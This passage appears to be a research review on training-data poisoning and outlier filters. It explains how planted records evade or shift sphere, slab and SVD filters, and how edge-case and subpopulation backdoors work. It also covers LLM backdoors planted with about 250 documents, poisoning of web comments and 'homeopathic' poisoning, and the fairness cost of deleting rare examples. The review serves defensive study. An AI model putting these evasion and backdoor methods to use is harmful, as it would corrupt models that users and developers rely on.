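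Koh and colleagues ran each filter separately and scored each attack by its result against the filter that stopped it best. The table shows the highest test error they reached by this measure, with the filter deleting 5% of each class. The figures for 1% poison come from the first attack alone.

| Dataset | No poison | 1% poison | 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 1 and 7 | 0.7% | little change | little change |
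| Dogfish, dogs and fish | 1.3% | 5% | 8% |
| Enron, spam and ordinary email | 2.9% | 13% | 24% |
| IMDB, film reviews | 11.9% | not tested | 29% |
| MNIST, all ten digits | 7.5% | not tested | 14% |

With 3% poison, the spam classifier made about eight times as many mistakes as before. The classifier that distinguished two digits was safe, as Steinhardt and colleagues had predicted with their certificate for small amounts of poison. Koh and colleagues suspect that the text datasets are easier to attack because they have more features and less clearly separated classes, but they leave the question open.

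These attackers had big advantages because they knew the genuine training data, the test set and the training method. When Koh and colleagues changed the training method without telling the attacker, the attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the loss filter became much more effective because an attacker needs a good guess at the final model to keep the loss on the poison low. The classifiers were also linear, meaning they separate two classes with a flat boundary, and it was unclear whether the attacks would work against neural networks.

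With the sphere filter in place, stronger regularisation generally increased the error, even though regularisation penalises large parameters and so limits how far any one record can shift the model. This is probably because a heavily regularised model cannot fit both the poison and the genuine data, and so fits the genuine data worse.

### Why planted records are safer in a group

The nearest-neighbour and loss filters tend to miss large groups of similar planted records. The SVD filter also tends to miss them, because a concentrated group can pull one of the main directions of variation towards itself.

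Koh and colleagues proved that clustering the poison does not weaken it against two common linear classifiers. The proof assumes that the filter is fixed and that its accepted region for each class is convex, which means that any point on a straight line between two accepted records is also accepted. Under these conditions, if an attacker can produce some model with a given number of planted records spread over the accepted regions, the same number placed at just two locations, one per class, will produce it too. The result allows fractional copies of a record, but this makes little difference when there are many copies.

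A developer could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can avoid this by adding a little random noise to each copy. The copies stay close enough together to pass the filter.

The sphere and slab filters are harder to fool this way, because a small group cannot move a class centre very far. The attacker instead constrains the optimisation to keep the poison inside the region these filters permit. In the tests of the first attack, the result would have been the same without the nearest-neighbour and SVD filters. The sphere filter was essential, because without it the attacker could place records at any distance and change the model arbitrarily.

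### Moving the filter

If the developer computes the filter from the same data, an attacker can use the poison to move the filter instead of fitting the poison to it. This idea dates back to at least 2009. Steinhardt and colleagues cite work from that year by Rubinstein and colleagues on poisoning principal component analysis, which is closely related to the SVD method.

A simple calculation shows how much poison it takes to move a sphere. Suppose a filter accepts any record within distance $r$ of the average of all records accepted so far, and updates the average after each one. It starts with $n$ genuine records, and the attacker then plants $m$ records one at a time, each just inside the current edge and always in the same direction. The $i$-th planted record moves the average by $r/(n+i)$, so the total shift is

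$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{r}{n+i} \approx r \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{m}{n}\right).$$

With 3 planted records per 100 genuine ones, the filter's centre moves by 3% of the radius. Moving it by a full radius would take about 1.7 planted records for every genuine one. This fits Koh and colleagues' finding that the permitted region stayed nearly constant with up to 3% poison. Recomputing the filter during the attack raised the error on Enron by only a few percentage points.

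The slab filter is easier to manipulate than the sphere filter because it depends on the line between two centres, and moving one centre turns that line. For example, suppose two classes of 100 records each are centred on (0, 0) and (10, 0), and an attacker plants 60 records at (8, 12) with the first class's label. Under the true centres, each planted record would have a slab score of 10 × 8 = 80. But the planted records move the first centre to (3, 4.5), which turns the line enough to reduce their score to 1.25. They now look almost perfectly ordinary, although they lie most of the way towards the other class. The sphere filter uses their distance from the centre, which falls only from 14.4 to 9.0, compared with 5.4 for a record at the old centre.

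Steinhardt and colleagues built essentially this attack against the two filters combined. On the MNIST digits with 30% poison, it placed nearly all the planted records at one location, rotated the slab, and produced the 40% error reported earlier. Koh and colleagues' first attack allows a cleaner comparison on the same data and with the same share of poison. It raised the error by 1.1 percentage points when the attacker treated the filter as fixed and by 7.5 points when the attacker recomputed it at each step, so most of the damage came from manipulating the filter.

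Many filters remove a fixed share of each class, so they delete a genuine record for every planted one that escapes. In the example above, a slab filter set to delete 5% of the first class would remove 8 of its 160 records, and probably all 8 would be genuine. An attacker could also choose the poison so that the filter deletes especially useful records. Koh and colleagues mention this possibility but don't try it in their attacks, so their error rates may understate the error an attacker could cause.

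### Hiding in the tail

An attacker who targets only a few inputs doesn't need to raise the model's overall error. The tail of the data distribution is a good place for such an attack because it contains few genuine records, and these are hard for a filter to distinguish from planted ones.

*Attack of the Tails* (2020) introduced edge-case backdoors in federated learning, where participants send model updates to a server. The attacker chooses inputs that seem easy to classify but are unlikely to appear in the training or test data, and makes the shared model misclassify them. With the airplane classifier, one participant might train on cockpit views labelled "truck". Hardly any honest participants have cockpit views, so few updates counteract the attack. The test set also contains hardly any, so test accuracy does not reveal the attack.

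With careful tuning, the attack worked in image classification, text recognition, text prediction and sentiment analysis. The paper also proves that, in general, a model robust to backdoors must be robust to evasion, and achieving robustness to evasion was a major unsolved problem. A server could reject more of the unusual updates, but it would then exclude more honest participants too.

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks meant to make a model misclassify a group of similar records but behave normally elsewhere. These attacks need no trigger, because the model misclassifies ordinary members of the group. *Fragile Giants* (2024) describes a version that changes labels. The attacker can find a suitable group by clustering records according to a model's internal features, then supply records from that group with the wrong label.

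Suppose 50 of the 5,000 bird photographs in CIFAR-10's training set show owls at night, and an attacker adds 100 more, all labelled "cat". Two-thirds of these pictures are now labelled "cat". If the model learns the majority label, it will classify almost every owl at night as a cat. But if such pictures are as rare in the test set as they were in the training set before the attack, about one image in a thousand, overall accuracy will fall by only about 0.1 percentage points.

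Jagielski and colleagues found their attacks effective on a variety of datasets and models, and proved that under some assumptions no defence can stop them. A possible reason is that a filter that uses only the data can't tell which labels are correct. For example, a dataset of owls with 50 correct labels and 100 planted false ones looks the same as one in which the 100 are correct and the 50 are mistakes. If the filter keeps the majority, it will delete the correctly labelled owls.

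*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) ran strong attacks against many subpopulations of Adult, a standard dataset of census records, and found large differences in how easily they could be poisoned. An average success rate would therefore be a poor guide to the risk for any one subpopulation.

### Does a shorter tail leave less room for poison?

If poisoned points sit among the outliers, removing outliers should leave attackers fewer places to put them. Koh and colleagues' experiments with 1% poison give direct evidence that narrowing the permitted region limits the damage. Without the slab filter, their first attack could reach 4% error on the two MNIST digits and 8% on Dogfish. With the filter, the digits were nearly unaffected and the error on Dogfish was 5%. These figures are averages over the whole test set, so they don't show what happened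 to rare groups.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, describe the trade-off mathematically. In their regression model, the developer caps extreme values at a level $\tau$. A low cap limits what poison can do, but it also loses some of the signal carried by rare genuine examples. The best cap balances the two. If the probability of a genuine value above $u$ falls as $u^{-q}$, then with plenty of data and the best cap,

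$$\text{extra loss} \propto \varepsilon^{\,2 - 2/q} ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the data (not the privacy parameter). A smaller $q$ means a heavier tail. Halving the poison halves the extra loss when $q = 2$ and cuts it to about 35% when $q = 4$. If the tail is extremely light, the figure approaches 25%. Small amounts of poison therefore do relatively more harm when the genuine data has a heavy tail. The result concerns overall accuracy, not backdoors, and capping a value is gentler than deleting the record.

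However, filtering can also increase the planted share of a class, which happens whenever it removes a smaller proportion of the planted records than of the genuine ones. In the earlier example, the filter deletes 20 of the tail class's 50 genuine records. If an attacker has added 10 records and all of them survive, their share of the class rises from 10 in 60 (17%) to 10 in 40 (25%). Tightly grouped poison in a sparse region could easily meet this condition.

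The remaining poison may not become more influential. The argument that it does assumes that genuine data dilutes poison, but recent experiments on language models have shown that it often doesn't.

### A near-constant number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training data. Each document contained a piece of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger.

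The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests containing a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also had little effect on the attack's success.

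This makes a percentage a poor measure of how safe a dataset is. If 100 documents are too few and 250 are enough, a filter facing 250 planted documents may have to catch 150 of them, or 60%. If the attacker plants 2,500, the filter has to catch 96% to get down to 100. Souly and colleagues did not test filters, and their random tokens would probably be easy to spot. An attacker would need to make the documents look more natural, which might change how many are needed.

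Attackers seem able to get enough documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied attackers who post comments on web pages that developers later collect. It estimated that 0.13% of attempts would end up in the final dataset, so planting 250 documents would require posting on about 190,000 pages. The comments did not seem to lower the scores that quality filters gave the pages.

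The backdoor must also survive later training. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened one of their backdoors, but they did not test the full process that turns a language model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026) tested that process on models of up to four billion parameters and found that a backdoor could survive it, although the backdoor was far weaker when they planted only 2,500 documents.

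### Poison that needs clean data to work

Adding clean data can even make poisoning more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 records it produced contained no German words. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these records alone, never answered in German. But after fine-tuning on the same records plus 100,000 clean number lists for other users, it answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

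The longer training was not the cause, because training on the poison alone for as many steps as the largest mixture still produced no German. Using 20 times as much poison produced at most 4% German.

Clarke and colleagues explain the result by ambiguity. In the poisoned records, the number task and the name always occur together, so either could account for the German influence. Training on these records alone mostly ties it to the task, which is absent from ordinary conversation. The clean records contain the task without the influence, which leaves the name as the better explanation. In their simplified regression model, the strength of the backdoor is

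$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)} ,$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean records. Here $q$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how strongly training resists tying the influence to the task and to the name. With 5,000 poisoned records and the illustrative values they chose ($a = 50$, $c = 1{,}500$), $L$ is 0.03 with no clean records, 0.37 with 1,000 closely matching ones, and 0.76 with 100,000.

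The effect also appeared in a small image classifier, which is closer to the filters discussed so far. Clarke and colleagues planted 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and labelled "7". When they put the patch on digits they had not poisoned, the model classified 9.8% of them as 7s. This rose to 60.5% after they added 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4, but fell to 6.2% when they instead added 9,000 clean images of the other digits, so the extra data had to resemble the poison to strengthen the attack.

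A developer who tests a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone could therefore clear a batch that becomes harmful in the full dataset. The language models in these experiments were small, with at most eight billion parameters, and the poison was artificial, but the image result suggests that the problem isn't limited to language models.

It also complicates the argument about thinning the tail. If clean records that resemble the poison strengthen a backdoor, deleting them might weaken it. This is only an inference, because Clarke and colleagues added records and never removed any. The effect of deletion probably depends on the attack. A clean picture without the white patch is consistent with the patch meaning "7", and may even help the model learn that link. But a correctly labelled owl directly contradicts a planted owl labelled "cat", so deleting genuine owls should help the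 attacker. Experiments directly support the claim that a narrower permitted region leaves less room for poison. On this evidence, the claim that thinning a rare region strengthens the poison left there is a plausible inference for subpopulation attacks and a doubtful one for backdoors.

### How defenders respond

A developer can fit the filter to trusted data so that an attacker cannot move it, but a small trusted set will miss much of the tail. If a subpopulation makes up 0.1% of the data, a random trusted set of 200 records has an 82% chance of containing none of it, and a filter fitted to that set may treat the whole group as suspicious. Koh and colleagues say it is an open question whether a developer can use a small trusted set to defeat attackers without rejecting genuine records that differ from it. They also warn that an attacker might get poison into the trusted set.

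Defenders with trusted data can also judge a record by its effect on a model. One method trains a model on the trusted set with and without the record, and rejects the record if the two models differ too much. This works best when each poisoned record does harm on its own. If the attack needs 200 similar records, any one of them may change the model very little, and Clarke and colleagues show that a record's effect can also depend on the rest of the data.

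A few extreme records can drag a centre towards them and make a second planted group look ordinary. Repeated filtering, in which the developer deletes the extreme records, recomputes the centre and scores the data again, may expose the second group. However, a group that passes because its members are close together can pass every round. Five rounds that each delete 5% of the remaining data also leave only 77% of the original, and rare records are likely to make up a disproportionate share of the loss.

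Koh and colleagues doubt that better outlier detectors will solve the problem, because an attacker could distort the data's statistics even if the detector modelled the genuine data perfectly. They see more promise in robust estimation methods, which provably limit the harm that a minority of bad records can do, under assumptions about how the genuine data is distributed.

Certified partitioning works without identifying the poison. The developer uses a fixed rule to split the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote. Suppose 70 out of 100 models vote "airplane" for a picture and 20 vote "truck". Each planted record goes into only one part, so at worst it switches one vote from "airplane" to "truck" and narrows the lead of 50 by two. An attacker who adds 24 records therefore cannot change the answer, whatever the records contain and however normal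 they look.

The guarantee requires more models, each trained on less data, as the number of planted records grows. Protecting an answer against 250 of them requires a lead of more than 500 votes, and so more than 500 models, each trained on less than 0.2% of the data if the parts are equal. The method also reduces the influence of rare examples. If the training set contains one cockpit photograph, only one of the 100 models is trained on it, and the other 99 can outvote that model even though the filter has deleted nothing.

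## What is lost when genuine rare examples are removed?

Deleting one of 5,000 ordinary airplane photographs does little harm, but a model trained without the only cockpit view may get most cockpit views wrong. Feldman developed a theory of this effect, which describes how much accuracy a model loses when it fails to learn records unlike any others in the training set.

### Why a single example can matter

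Feldman argues that a model's main difficulty is having too few examples of rare things, so even one example is worth memorising because some future inputs will resemble it. He proposed this to explain why the most accurate models memorised heavily. Deep learning models typically get 95% to 100% of their training records right, even on tasks where their test accuracy is only 50% to 80%, and they can only do this by memorising many labels, including wrong ones. On the standard view, a well-tuned training algorithm should avoid memorising an odd record, because doing so complicates the model without making it more accurate on anything else.

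The theory divides the data into $N$ subpopulations, each with a single right label. The frequency of a subpopulation, $\alpha$, is the probability that a randomly chosen record belongs to it, in training or in use. The frequencies are drawn at random from a list of possible values, then rescaled to add up to 1. The training algorithm isn't given these frequencies, only $n$ training records. When exactly one of those records comes from a particular subpopulation, that record is called a singleton.

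A subpopulation that turned up once might be fairly common or vanishingly rare. The probability of its appearing exactly once is $n\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$. Weighting the possible frequencies by this probability gives the expected frequency of a singleton's subpopulation,

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2 (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]} ,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the possible frequencies. In the simplest version of the theory, a trained model that gets a singleton wrong gets its whole subpopulation wrong, which adds $\tau_1$ to the test error on average. Therefore

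$$\text{err}(A) \ge \text{opt} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[m_1] .$$

Here $\text{err}(A)$ is the expected test error of the training algorithm $A$, $\text{opt}$ is the lowest expected error that any algorithm could achieve, and $\mathbb{E}[m_1]$ is the average number of singletons that the trained model gets wrong. The full bound adds similar terms for subpopulations that appear twice, three times and so on. A deleted singleton counts towards $m_1$ unless the model trained on the remaining data predicts its label correctly.

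Suppose a training set has 10,000 records, and 1,000 of the subpopulations each have a frequency of 1 in 10,000, together making up 10% of the data. Each has a chance of $0.9999^{9999}$, or about 0.368, of appearing exactly once, so about 368 of them are singletons. About as many don't appear at all, and the other 264 appear at least twice. A filter that deletes every singleton removes the only example of about 368 subpopulations, which account for about 3.7% of test inputs. With ten classes and no other clue to the label, the model would still guess a tenth of these correctly, so accuracy would fall by about 3.3 percentage points. Deleting 368 records at random would remove only about 14 of the singletons and affect about 0.14% of test inputs.

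It is hard to keep the useful singletons and delete the rest. Suppose, for example, that another 10% of the data comes from a million subpopulations, each so rare that another example from it will probably never appear.

| Subpopulations | Frequency of each | Expected singletons | Test inputs that lose their only example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 368 | 3.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 million | 999 | 0.01% |

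The 999 extremely rare records are almost worthless, and a developer who could identify them could delete them safely. But all 1,367 singletons appear only once, and nothing in the training set distinguishes those 999 from the 368 useful ones. To keep the 368, the model has to memorise all 1,367. Feldman's central claim is that this is why accurate models also memorise useless records.

In a more realistic case, frequencies follow Zipf's law: the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third is one-third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training records, about 17% of the records are the only example of their subpopulation. Feldman calculates that a model that failed to learn these records would have an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible model, which gets about 15% wrong in a task with ten classes.

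The loss depends on how much of the data comes from subpopulations with frequencies near $1/n$, not just on the number of singletons. Much rarer subpopulations matter less because they hardly ever come up again, as do much more common ones because they have other examples in the data. If the developer in the first example collected 100,000 records, each of the 1,000 subpopulations would appear about ten times and on average fewer than one would be a singleton, so the same filter would do almost no harm to them.

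The bound also assumes that the model learns about the whole subpopulation from one example. Feldman relaxes this by multiplying $\tau_1$ by a factor between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the model's predictions within a subpopulation are correlated. A factor of 0.5 would halve the guaranteed loss. He proves that the factor is high for some simple classifiers and argues that neural networks probably behave similarly, which experiments can test.

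### Deleting memorised records and retraining

Feldman and Zhang tested the theory on MNIST, ImageNet and CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes with 500 training images each. They used the memorisation scores described earlier, estimated from 2,000 models for ImageNet and 4,000 for each of the other two. They then retrained without the most memorised records and, for comparison, without an equal number of randomly chosen records. On ImageNet, deleting the 32% of records with scores of at least 0.3 lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for random deletion.

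As a group, memorised records are therefore only slightly more useful than average ones. Some of them are mislabelled, and deleting those should improve the model, which would hide part of the loss from deleting the others. These figures are also a poor guide to the loss a poisoning filter would cause, because no sensible filter would delete a third of the data.

To find the records that matter most, Feldman and Zhang used the same trained models to estimate the influence of each training record $i$ on each test input $j$:

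$$\text{infl}(i,j) = P(\text{right on } j \mid i \text{ in training}) - P(\text{right on } j \mid i \text{ left out}) .$$

They looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
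| Test images in these pairs | 33 (0.33%) | 888 (8.88%) | 1,462 (2.92%) |
| Test images that depend on just one training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

The training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs make up at most 2% of the training set. Deleting them lowered test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%, averaged over 100 training runs. On the 888 test images in the pairs, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounted for nearly all of the overall drop. As the theory predicts, each of these training images helps with one or two similar inputs and does little for the rest.

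The experiment gives strong evidence that such records exist, but it overstates how much an ordinary filter would reduce accuracy. Feldman and Zhang chose the records for their influence on the same test images they later used to measure accuracy, and an ordinary filter would remove such a damaging set only by accident. CIFAR-100 also contains many near-duplicates, some of them split between the training and test sets. Influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or from photographs taken together. However, more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs of training and test images looked alike without coming from the same set of photographs.

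The experiments also suggest that some filters will keep these records. When Feldman and Zhang kept the features of a fully trained network and retrained only its last layer, 38 images had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The trained features had placed the memorised images close to others of the same class. A filter that measures distances between these features may therefore keep many rare records that a filter based on raw pixels or memorisation scores would delete.

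### Are memorised records mostly mistakes?

If most memorised records were mislabelled, a developer could delete them all and gain accuracy. Experiments in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) support part of this view. After five passes over data in which 20% to 80% of the labels were false, simple neural networks still gave the true label for 83% to 96% of the mislabelled records. Test accuracy peaked between the third and sixth passes, then fell as the networks began to memorise the false labels.

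*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found a similar result on a larger scale. It trained an image model on ImageNet with 10% false labels and a penalty on memorisation. The penalty made the model fit fewer of the false labels, while its accuracy on correctly labelled training images stayed high. Test accuracy was highest at a penalty strength where the difference between fitting false and correct labels was especially clear.

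These results are compatible with the theory. Labels falsified at random mostly fall on ordinary images, and the networks' early answers show that the rest of the data was enough to correct them. Feldman says that memorising a false label in a well-represented subpopulation is unnecessary and can be harmful. Singletons are more difficult because no other record reveals the right label. The model should still learn a singleton's label if the developer has reason to think that it is more likely to be right than any other. In the worked example, deleting the singletons causes a loss of 3.3 percentage points, which would fall only to about 2.6 if one label in five were replaced with a random one.

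An older objection came from Arpit and colleagues, who found in 2017 that some regularisation methods made networks worse at fitting random labels without much effect on their accuracy with true labels. They concluded that learning doesn't require memorisation. Feldman replies that nearly all of these networks still fitted the true training labels almost perfectly, although their test accuracy was at most 78%, so they were still memorising, though less readily.

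The share of memorised records that are mistakes varies by dataset. In the checks by Northcutt and colleagues, about half of the flagged ImageNet images had label errors, compared with a fifth of those from CIFAR-10. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cites a separate mathematical argument that accurate learning requires memorising singletons. It also warns that memorisation may harm a model when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how closely these theoretical settings resemble typical datasets.

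Other work suggests the theory extends beyond image classifiers. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022), the first test on language tasks, found that deleting the most memorised records lowered accuracy more than deleting the same number at random. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that models can combine rare features they have memorised separately. If so, deleting a record may also cause errors on some inputs outside its subpopulation, and Feldman's bound doesn't include these errors.

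### Who bears the loss?

The loss falls mainly on groups with few records. Feldman gives an example with two groups, each containing 5,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. The larger group has 50,000 training records and the smaller has 10,000. Limiting every record's memorisation score to 0.5 raises the error by about 1.5 percentage points in the larger group and 3.5 in the smaller. By the same formula, deleting singletons, which are the only records from their subpopulations, would raise the error by about 3.3 points in the larger group and 7.9 in the smaller. The smaller group is affected more because it depends more on singletons.

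A filter may also delete a larger share of a minority group than of the majority. *Fair Outlier Detection* (2020) notes that the majority's behaviour largely defines what counts as normal, so a detector may flag minorities more often. Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024), in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, tested this on simulated data, which let them control the differences between groups. They started with two groups of 1,000 people and made the same share of each group true outliers, either 5% or 10%. They then changed one group by removing some of its members, removing only some of its true outliers, making its measurements noisier, or giving some members features typical of the other group.

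All four detectors in the study treated the groups unequally under some of these changes, but their weaknesses differed. The local outlier factor compares a record's distance from its neighbours with the distances around those neighbours, so it partly adjusts for sparse regions. Isolation forest counts the random cuts needed to separate a record from the rest. Ding and colleagues trace the unfairness to mismatches between a detector's assumptions and properties of a group, such as how spread out it is or whether it forms several clusters. These properties can be natural, so correcting measurement errors won't always remove the unfairness.

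The inequality is sometimes small. *Picket* (2020) describes a tool for finding corrupted records in tables. In tests on two demographic datasets, the gap between majority and minority groups was below 0.05 on its fairness measure for most sensitive attributes. A gap of that size can still matter, since deletion rates of 5% and 10% differ by only 0.05 although one is double the other. The minority group also combined all the less common values of an attribute, which together could cover nearly 20% of the records, so much smaller groups may fare worse.

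Cleaning methods unrelated to poisoning raise the same concern. In *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues examined which records common error detectors flag in five datasets, and how this relates to sex, race and age. They report that cleaning can make a model's decisions less fair. In *The Impact of Generalization Techniques*, Hassanpour, Zarei and colleagues (2024) deleted the images most exposed to membership inference from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and deliberately biased versions of both. After they removed three successive layers of such images, the models were less accurate and more biased, with or without differentially private training.

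### Methods that help minorities can help attackers

Some training methods do the reverse of outlier removal. They give more weight to records that are difficult for a model to learn, on the assumption that these records come from neglected groups. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Kaya and colleagues, 2024) tested what these methods do when some of the difficult records are poison.

The experiments used two image datasets with very small groups. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images of land birds and water birds, mostly shown against matching backgrounds. A model can do well on average by relying on the background, but it will then misclassify water birds on land. CelebA has 162,770 photographs of faces, which the model classifies as blond or not blond, and only 0.9% of them show blond men.

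One of the methods, Just Train Twice (JTT), first trains a heavily regularised model and notes which training records it gets wrong. It then trains a second model with each of those records counted 100 times for Waterbirds and 50 times for CelebA. The table shows which Waterbirds images JTT selected when 1% of the data carried a backdoor triggered by a white square.

| Images | Share of training set | Share selected by JTT |
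|---|---|---|
| Birds on their usual background | 94.0% | 5.0% |
| Land birds on water | 3.8% | 36.9% |
| Water birds on land | 1.2% | 94.6% |
| Planted images | 1.0% | 98.5% |

JTT found nearly all of the smallest group, as intended, but it found an even larger share of the poisoned images. These rates imply that poisoned images rose from 1% of the training data in the first round to about 11% in the second.

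Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues measured the effect on attacks by comparing the usual methods with versions that they had prevented from giving extra weight to poison. When JTT could give poison extra weight, the backdoor's success rate rose from 0.5% to 20.4% on Waterbirds and from 0.3% to 97.7% on CelebA. For an attack on a subpopulation of Waterbirds, it rose from 0.8% to 31.4%. GEORGE, which gives more weight to small clusters of records, raised the Waterbirds backdoor's success rate from 0.4% to 15.8%. The increase was only about 7 percentage points for an attack that uses correctly labelled poison to make the model misclassify five chosen images, which amounts to one more misclassified image across three training runs.

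Part of the increase may come from the comparison, because JTT dilutes the poison to about 0.1% of the data when it multiplies other records by 100 but not the poison. Comparing JTT with ordinary training avoids this problem. On CelebA with 2% poison, the subpopulation attack lowered accuracy on its target group by 0.3% with ordinary training and by 46.8% with JTT.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

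Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a loss-based rule cannot pick out minority records without picking out poison. Their theorem covers two classes and two backgrounds, which make four groups. The attacker takes genuine records from the group the model has learned best and flips their labels, without adding a trigger.

Suppose the model gives the right label an average probability of 0.95 in the best-learned group and 0.40 in a minority group. A planted record from the best-learned group carries the wrong label, so the model gives that label an average probability of 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. The planted records are therefore harder to fit than the minority records. The proof assumes that there are few enough planted records for them to be harder to fit than every genuine group. This ordering would fail if the model gave the right label an average probability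 below 0.05 in some minority group.

The ordering of averages isn't enough, because individual records vary. Let $\mu_c$ be the average probability that the model gives to the label on a clean record from the chosen group, and $\mu_p$ the average for a planted record. The theorem assumes that the probabilities for the two kinds of record are independent and have the same standard deviation, $\sigma$. For any $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, if

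$$\sigma \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\epsilon}} - 1}\;\cdot\;\frac{\mu_c - \mu_p}{2} ,$$

then a randomly chosen planted record has a higher loss than a randomly chosen clean one with probability greater than $1 - \epsilon$.

With averages of 0.40 and 0.05, the theorem guarantees this ordering 90% of the time only if $\sigma$ is at most 0.041. That is a very narrow spread for probabilities, and real minority groups probably vary much more, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

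The theorem also matters less for filters than the label "impossibility result" suggests. If poison has the highest loss, a method that gives extra weight to high-loss records will amplify the poison before it reaches the minority records. A filter that deletes high-loss records would delete the poison first, and with the right threshold it could stop before reaching the minority records. But a developer doesn't know the right threshold, and in practice the losses of poisoned and minority records overlap.

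### What a poisoning defence does to small groups

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues studied deletion directly using EPIc, a defence that repeatedly removes records during training if their gradients are isolated from the others. It removed nearly all of the poison, but also most of the smallest group, at a similar rate. The table compares the standard defence with a version that could not delete minority records. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group the model classifies least well.

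| Dataset and attack | Worst-group accuracy, minorities spared | Worst-group accuracy, standard EPIc | Overall accuracy, spared and standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, backdoor | 59.0% | 55.8% | 95.5%, 95.0% |
| Waterbirds, subpopulation attack | 59.1% | 55.3% | 94.6%, 94.2% |
| Waterbirds, five chosen images | 50.2% | 43.5% | 95.8%, 94.6% |
| CelebA (a 10% sample), backdoor | 54.8% | 40.5% | 93.9%, 94.0% |

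On CelebA, deleting minority records lowered accuracy for the worst-off group by 14 percentage points, while overall accuracy stayed the same. The Waterbirds results are less certain, because each figure is an average of three runs and the losses are no larger than the variation between runs.

The loss on CelebA also shrank as the dataset grew. It was about 9 points with 20% of the images, 4 with half and 2 with all of them, and the 2-point loss is also within the variation between runs. A larger dataset may leave enough minority records to make up for the deleted ones, as Feldman's theory would suggest. Severe losses may therefore mostly affect small datasets, or groups that are still tiny in large ones.

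Robust aggregation in federated learning did more damage. Taking the median of the participants' updates instead of their average lowered worst-group accuracy by 24 points, while overall accuracy rose slightly. A trimmed mean lowered worst-group accuracy by 46 points and overall accuracy by 11. Both rules probably ignored honest updates that carried information about small groups.

### Can a developer protect both?

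Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tried to combine the two kinds of method on Waterbirds. They used EPIc to list suspected poison, then ran JTT but stopped it from giving extra weight to anything on the list. The list grew as EPIc ran longer.

| When EPIc stopped | Worst-group accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Not used | 78.0% | 20.4% |
| Epoch 3 | 76.5% | 14.8% |
| Epoch 5 | 73.4% | 6.7% |
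| Epoch 7 | 42.3% | 0.9% |
| Perfect list of the poison | 81.4% | 0.5% |

They consider the attempt a failure because getting the attack success rate below 1% lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 35 points. The results in the middle of the table are more encouraging, since stopping at epoch 5 cut the attack success rate by two-thirds and lowered worst-group accuracy by about 5 points. But an attack that works 7% of the time may still be unacceptable, and a developer who doesn't know which records are poison would have trouble choosing when to stop.

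Other researchers have tried to build fairness into the detector. *FairOD* (2020) trains a neural network to flag similar shares of the majority and minority while still ranking the riskiest records highest within each group. This prevents a detector from flagging people just because their group is small. But FairOD, one of the four detectors Ding and colleagues tested, also became unfair under some of their changes to the data.

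Flagging the same share of records in every group could also help an attacker. Suppose a small group has 50 genuine records, an attacker plants 10 more, and the filter may flag only 5% of each group. The filter can delete 3 of the 60 records, so at least 7 planted records survive even if its ranking is perfect. Equal rates make sense when outliers are equally common in every group, but an attacker can easily change that by planting records in just one.

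*Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models* (2019) argues that solving one of the problems of dirty, biased and adversarial data doesn't automatically solve the others. It proposes a framework, MLClean, that handles all three together.

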